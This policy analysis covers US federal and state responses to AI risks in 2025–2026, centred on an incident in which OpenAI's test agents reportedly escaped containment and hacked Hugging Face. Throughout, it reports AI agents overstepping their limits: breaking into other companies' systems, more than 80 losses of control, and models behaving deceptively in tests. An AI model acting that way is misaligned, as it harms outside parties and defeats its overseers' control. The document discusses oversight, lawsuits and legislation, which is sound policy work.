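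The investigators wrote that concern about a damaging report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions. Federal air crash investigators do not have this problem, because an airline cannot refuse to let them in. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it expects could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

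### What federal and state officials did

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, received a briefing and monitored the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The bureau declined to comment, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

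On 31 July, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, concerned that OpenAI seemed not to have detected the attack as it happened. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published their letter. By 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*). The FTC was investigating the company too, and in October the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports. As of early December, no federal agency appears to have penalized OpenAI over the attack or published its own account of it.

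State officials went further. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware then issued its own subpoena, a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

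### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

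According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the lawsuit also revealed that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about and by answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material.

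Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, such as polluting a river. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, based on a very large number of individual marketing messages.

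OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in this. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test that a contractor had set up incorrectly. However, American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having radios aboard, although few tugs had them.

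OpenAI's own account of the June and July alerts supports the claim that it could have foreseen trouble. The deception claim is harder to assess until a court compares the company's promises with its practices. Public nuisance is also an uncertain basis for the lawsuit. California used it to win money from lead paint makers, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid maker in 2021.

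### What a different law would have changed

A duty to report incidents would have changed who knew about the agents' behavior, but it probably would not have stopped the attack. If companies had been required to tell a federal agency within 72 hours whenever agents took over an internal system, OpenAI's report on the 5 July discovery would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Officials would have had three days to understand the report and act, with no power to stop the tests. OpenAI also says its leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, so the report might have described a routine security problem.

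The reporting duty would have made little difference to the public announcement, since OpenAI made one a day after connecting the two events. It would have mattered more for the 80 other incidents, because the government would have received reports of them without having to ask. A good reporting law could also have given officials a right to investigate, instead of letting OpenAI set the scope of the investigation.

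Requiring a license to release a model would have made almost no difference when OpenAI's models hacked another company's systems. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking, and it had released its latest public models only after weeks of talks with officials, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026).

Requiring a license for dangerous AI tests might have prevented the attack. Laboratories must already register with the federal government to work with the most dangerous pathogens, and inspectors check their containment measures. A similar rule for AI could require a company to stop testing after a containment failure until an outside inspector had approved the repairs. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have resumed its hacking tests on 7 July on its own authority. The inspector might still have missed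 the flaw that the agents used next, which even the software's maker did not know about. But a longer stop would have given people time to investigate what the agents had been doing.

Liability law works mainly through incentives. Hugging Face can probably sue OpenAI for negligence already, but would have to prove OpenAI was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its models cause even if it took reasonable care. That might have made OpenAI quicker to stop the test on 27 June, but the damage to Hugging Face was limited, so the payout would have been small for a company of OpenAI's size. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents, but Hugging Face seems to have little wish to bring one, as it has been working with OpenAI and its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent.

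None of these laws would have changed who detected the attack first, because that depended on how good each company's monitoring was. A law could improve monitoring only by setting standards for it.

### Six risks and the federal response

The government's binding instruments against cyberattacks are hacking law and export controls. The Commerce Department used export controls in June against two Anthropic models. Testing is voluntary, as were the classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to a House committee's staff in April, soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)). The administration has done more about cyberattacks than about any other AI risk, but its tests do not cover the part of the process where the largest known incident happened.

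Biological weapons are illegal, and federal rules govern laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but no federal rule requires an AI developer to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic was following its own policy when it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that risk. CAISI can test for biological risks by agreement, but the clearest public example of such work comes from the British AI Security Institute. The institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and worked on them weekly, according to a summary of OpenAI's announcement in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The American results in the same summary concern software security.

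The government can also act indirectly by setting rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which a would-be attacker may need to buy. In May 2025 Trump gave officials 90 days to revise the rules for orders by federally funded researchers, but they missed the deadline.

No binding federal instrument specifically addresses loss of control. The only federal measures that cover it are the September pledge and the task force's demand for incident reports. Covino and colleagues suggest that the White House could clarify that its testing framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. This would need no new law and would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began, but companies could still decline testing.

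General consumer protection law binds AI companies and covers harm to children from chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order did not require them to change anything. Federal law on children's online privacy covers only the personal data of children under 13.

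The main lawsuits have come from states. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and at least eight states had done so by November, Boone reported. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked extensively with ChatGPT, and alleges negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

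Federal law does little about job losses from AI. Since 1988, employers with at least 100 workers have generally had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. They do not have to say whether AI was a reason, although New York added a question about automation to its own state form in March 2025. The federal notice law does not cover jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring. The AI Action Plan proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work, which could improve the data but would not protect jobs.

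Strong federal laws prohibit employers and lenders from discriminating by race or sex, whether a person or a program makes the decision, but the administration has reduced enforcement. Software often discriminates without anyone intending it, so victims usually rely on the theory of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than others without a good reason. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. Workers can still sue, and in May 2025 a federal judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue a nationwide claim that screening software from the company Workday had discriminated against them. A defender of Trump's decision would say that disparate impact pushes companies toward quotas, much as the Justice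 Department argued against Colorado's AI law.

| Risk | Main federal instrument | Does it bind AI developers? | Documented use or gap, 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Hacking law, export controls, voluntary testing | The first two do; testing does not | Export controls took two Anthropic models off the market; the tests do not cover internal research models like OpenAI's |
| Biological weapons | Weapons and laboratory law, CAISI agreements | Not specifically | A British institute did the best-documented tests of safeguards |
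| Loss of control | September pledge, the task force's demand for reports | No clear legal basis | More than 80 incidents at OpenAI, which a state made public |
| Harm to children from chatbots | FTC powers, children's privacy law | Yes, but with no specific safety standard for chatbots | The FTC questioned seven companies; at least eight states sued OpenAI |
| Job losses | Notice of mass layoffs | Only as employers | Federal notices do not have to mention AI |
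| Discrimination | Civil rights and lending laws | Mostly employers and lenders; suppliers in some cases | Agencies reduced disparate impact enforcement; private lawsuits continue |

Congress wrote the laws relevant to the last three risks long before chatbots existed, and the problem is mostly what those laws cover or how far agencies enforce them. For biological weapons and loss of control, the government has hardly any law to enforce against a developer before harm occurs.

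### Two readings of the record

Defenders of the light-touch policy can say it has worked so far, since AI has not caused a catastrophe. When the government saw a problem, it used export controls and consumer protection law. This fits Trump's claim, quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, brought in outside investigators and published a detailed report, all without a federal order. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies more generally, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

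OpenAI deserves credit for its openness, but it was under pressure to disclose. Hugging Face had already told the public and law enforcement about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Executives at other AI companies then pressed OpenAI for details, and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The 80 other incidents are a better test of voluntary disclosure, and California went to court partly because it could not get a full account of them.

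Critics object that the warnings came from companies and outsiders. Hugging Face detected the July attack, Anthropic warned about Mythos, and Amazon researchers found the weakness that led to the ban on Fable 5. The British institute reported that two models behaved deceptively in its tests. In November 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) had predicted that voluntary information-sharing between labs and the government would probably be insufficient as transparency became more costly for companies. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

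This criticism is partly unfair, because regulators in every industry get most of their information from companies. But airlines, for example, must report accidents and serious incidents, and officials can ground an aircraft while they investigate. Binding law did not guarantee early detection either. SB 53 was in force throughout, and California learned of the attack no sooner than anyone else. Hawley may have the fairest view of the federal record. He calls the administration's informal testing "good" but wants more process around it.

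### Risks that have not materialized

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of how likely one is. The chance of getting through 2026 safely would be 99% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 99.99% if it were 0.01%, so someone who believed either figure in January would have almost no reason to change it in December. At a constant 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because next year's models will be more capable.

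Near misses are more informative because they are more common, but the public record lacks the figures needed to interpret them. OpenAI's 80 incidents would mean that agents escaped control once in 125,000 test runs if there were 10 million runs, but once in 1,250 if there were 100,000. Reported incidents could also rise because models are becoming more dangerous, because companies are running more tests, or because they are disclosing more.

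The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack is similarly hard to interpret. Safeguards may have stopped people, the models may not have been useful enough, or few people may have tried. Federal oversight could also have prevented harm without the public knowing. If the National Security Agency persuaded a developer to fix a dangerous model during a secret review, the public record would look the same as if the review had found nothing.

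## Proposals in Congress for binding rules

Only Congress can give federal officials general authority over frontier models. Members proposed several ways to do so in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026. The proposals range from loosening federal rules to letting the government take a model out of use.

### Waivers from existing rules

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations that hold back their products. Applicants would have to explain the risks to health, safety and consumers and how they planned to reduce them. Each waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it up to a total of ten years.

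Waivers could help companies that sell products such as AI medical tools, which may face rules that were not written with AI in mind. Waivers would change little for frontier models, because hardly any federal rules apply to their development.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft for comment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, as they called it in the House text, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue:

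- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using models internally, and follow it.
- They must hire a licensed private evaluator, called an independent verification organization, to report on them every six months.
- They must give the evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

Smaller frontier developers, with revenue above $50 million, would also have to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who signed up to receive the reports.

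The evaluator would have to judge both whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Under the draft, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditors in the September pledge only have to confirm that controls work as the company intended.

That standard is sensible but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1%, an expected loss of $100 billion. No evaluator can currently tell those two probabilities apart with much confidence.

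The draft would also write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through 2029, nearly seven times its 2026 budget. CAISI could pay experts up to the vice president's salary. But one clause might weaken enforcement by barring any government from using information that a company gives CAISI under CAISI's listed duties "to regulate an activity of such entity". Those duties include receiving audit results, so a company could argue that no government may use its own audit to regulate it.

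Officials would get no power to stop a dangerous model. A court could order a developer to comply with the law, but a developer that had complied could still release the model. CAISI's legal status, the safety duties and the limits on state law would all expire after three years. Since the audits could start as late as a year after enactment, each company might undergo only four or five before then.

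### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the four other members behind the draft introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules and license evaluators. A company's duties would depend on its size over the previous 36 months:

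| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a safety plan; pass through a yearly outside audit; regularly report risks from internal use |
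| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether its precautions are adequate |

Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a company found a way to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

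The bill would improve on California's SB 53 by making the under secretary set minimum requirements for safety plans, which SB 53 lacks, and by making developers report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report many of the 80 incidents that California learned about through its investigation, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

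Evaluators would have some reason to be strict. An evaluator would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But the developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, much as companies choose their credit rating agencies. People harmed by a model could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

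The system would also take a long time to start. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the under secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first evaluator with room for a client got its license that December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire an evaluator. Several generations of models could come out before then.

### Emergency orders

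Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
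3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The department has to show that the evidence supports its order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington, D.C.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. In the earlier example of two competing labs, one lab gained $150 million by skipping six weeks of safety work. Over those 42 days, a penalty of $10 million a day would total $420 million, more than the lab gained, while $1 million a day would total $42 million, too little to deter it.

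Anthropic would have had more protection under this process than it had during the June 2026 ban on Fable 5, because Commerce would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the order. But a ruling could have taken 40 days, more than twice as long as the ban lasted. The secretary would also have been reviewing his own decision, and courts could have heard only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. An airline that loses its certificate in an emergency gets a much faster and more independent review.

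The definition of imminent catastrophic risk is loose. Catastrophic risk means roughly what it does in California's SB 53, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be years away. A court might well require more urgency, but a secretary who wanted to stop a model could argue for the literal reading.

The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some of the improvised interventions of 2026, but not all, because the government could give a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology away from foreign competitors.

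On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the risk of catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring officials to go to court first would protect companies from arbitrary orders, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But officials would have to assemble convincing technical evidence before they could block a model.

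### Proposals in the Senate

Senators have gone further than the House on testing. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. Of these bills, this one is the closest to licensing. It would cover dangers that the voluntary tests miss, but delays at the department could hold up every major release.

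A year later, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. A duty of care is flexible because it doesn't rely on a list of technical requirements, but companies may not know what it requires until courts have decided several cases.

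Two senators sought unanimous consent for other bills on the Senate floor in September 2026, and both failed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought passage of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory.

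The table orders the proposals roughly by how much power they would give the government over a model.

| Proposal | Main provision | Who could stop a model | State law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SANDBOX Act (Cruz) | Waivers from federal rules | Nobody new | Unchanged |
| Great American AI Act draft | Safety plans and twice-yearly private audits | Nobody new | No laws specifically on model development for three years |
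| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation without licensed evaluators | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Compulsory federal testing | Developers could not release a model without taking part in the tests | No pre-emption |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and 72-hour incident reports | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | No separate state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date |
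| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care | The federal government | Overrides state AI laws |

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, whether or not it is a frontier model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft contains no federal replacement for that law.

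The FRONTIER Act is narrower but permanent. It would override state requirements only for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the act targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Neither proposal would have stopped California from suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because that lawsuit relies on general laws.

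Neither text delays pre-emption until the federal duties begin. If either became law, California would apparently have to stop enforcing its safety-plan requirement immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish the plans required by federal law. The federal incident-reporting system could take 180 days to open. Congress could easily fix this by letting state laws stand until the federal duties take effect.

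It is harder to say whether the federal government would enforce the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary, and the act does not require Senate confirmation. State attorneys general could also sue under the act, which is a useful safeguard. But once the US attorney general had sued a company over a violation, the states could not bring new cases over it, and their pending cases would pause. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could file first and settle for very little.

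Another option is to make federal law a minimum that states can exceed, as Congress has done with the minimum wage. Two House plans reported in November 2026 would keep stronger state laws. A federal minimum would protect states from a weak federal regulator, but companies would not get the single national standard they want in exchange for accepting federal rules.

### Why none has passed

Supporters of federal AI rules disagree about whether those rules should replace state laws. The Republicans among them generally want this pre-emption, while many Democrats and safety groups will accept it only in return for strong protections, if at all. Days before Trahan published her draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that pre-emption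 would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The FRONTIER Act arguably meets that test on catastrophic risk, because its duties are stricter than California's. The June draft is harder to defend, since it would suspend state laws on subjects it does not regulate. Members of both parties have refused to give up state powers before, most clearly when the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium.

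Republicans also disagree among themselves. Hawley wants compulsory testing and Kennedy wants an emergency switch. Cruz introduced a bill for waivers and later entered safety talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Those talks seemed the most likely route to a law in 2026, but negotiators disagreed over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

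Senate rules allow such disagreements to stall a bill. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks that route. Cruz objected to Warner's bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Otherwise, a bill generally needs 60 votes to end debate, as well as floor time that only the majority leader can readily provide. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By then, little time remained to act before the election, as *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported.

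Industry money gave legislators another reason to hesitate. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. But the industry was divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. No one knows how many votes this money changed, but other legislators could see that sponsoring an AI bill had made Bores a target.

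Trump's opposition made passage even less likely. Republican leaders had little reason to give floor time to a bill that divided their party and that the president might veto. A clear request from him could have changed that quickly. In 2025, White House support for pre-emption led House leaders to take it up twice.

### What the public wants

Most US adults support rules for AI safety, so public opinion does not explain the deadlock. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 US adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. They asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Respondents favored keeping the rules by 80% to 9%, with support from 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

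This result is more informative than most because the question included a trade-off. Almost anyone will say that AI should be safe if they don't have to give anything up for it. But the question did not mention China, which is Trump's main argument, and "rules" could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a license. The survey also came more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show how opinion changed afterward.

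Broad support produces laws only if voters care enough to reward or punish legislators. AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, according to Smith. A senator could therefore disappoint four out of five voters on AI and lose few of their votes, while a well-funded group that cares only about AI would reward or punish the senator over it.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Every bill that has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again. Democrats were mostly shut out of digital policy while in the minority, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, but they will now choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cruz will lose his position as chair of the Commerce Committee.

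Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms despite their spending, while those favoring safety rules did well. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, which Smith connects to the new Congress. Investors may have expected stricter rules, but a fall that large could have had several causes.

The new majority's committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval. They could subpoena OpenAI's full list of incidents, for example, or the secret August testing framework. Companies would probably comply with most subpoenas, but federal officials might refuse, and a court fight over documents can take years.

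The Senate could create a proposed committee on AI by its own resolution, as it did with its Intelligence Committee in 1976. AI bills now go to whichever committees cover their subjects. A single committee could build expertise and settle disputes earlier, but existing committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction, and lobbyists could focus their efforts on one committee.

Passing a law is much harder. Trump must sign a bill or let it become law unsigned. If he vetoes it, overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A party with 53 senators would need seven votes from the other side to end debate and 14 to override a veto.

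Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defense bill. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But many Republicans were voting for military pay and weapons, and they might prefer to remove an AI section from a future bill before it reached Trump.

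A compromise may be easier than overriding a veto. Trump said in November that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act would put his commerce secretary in charge of emergency orders. Democrats would have to trust the secretary to enforce the law. Many would want to keep state laws in case he did not, but Republicans would probably insist on replacing those laws.
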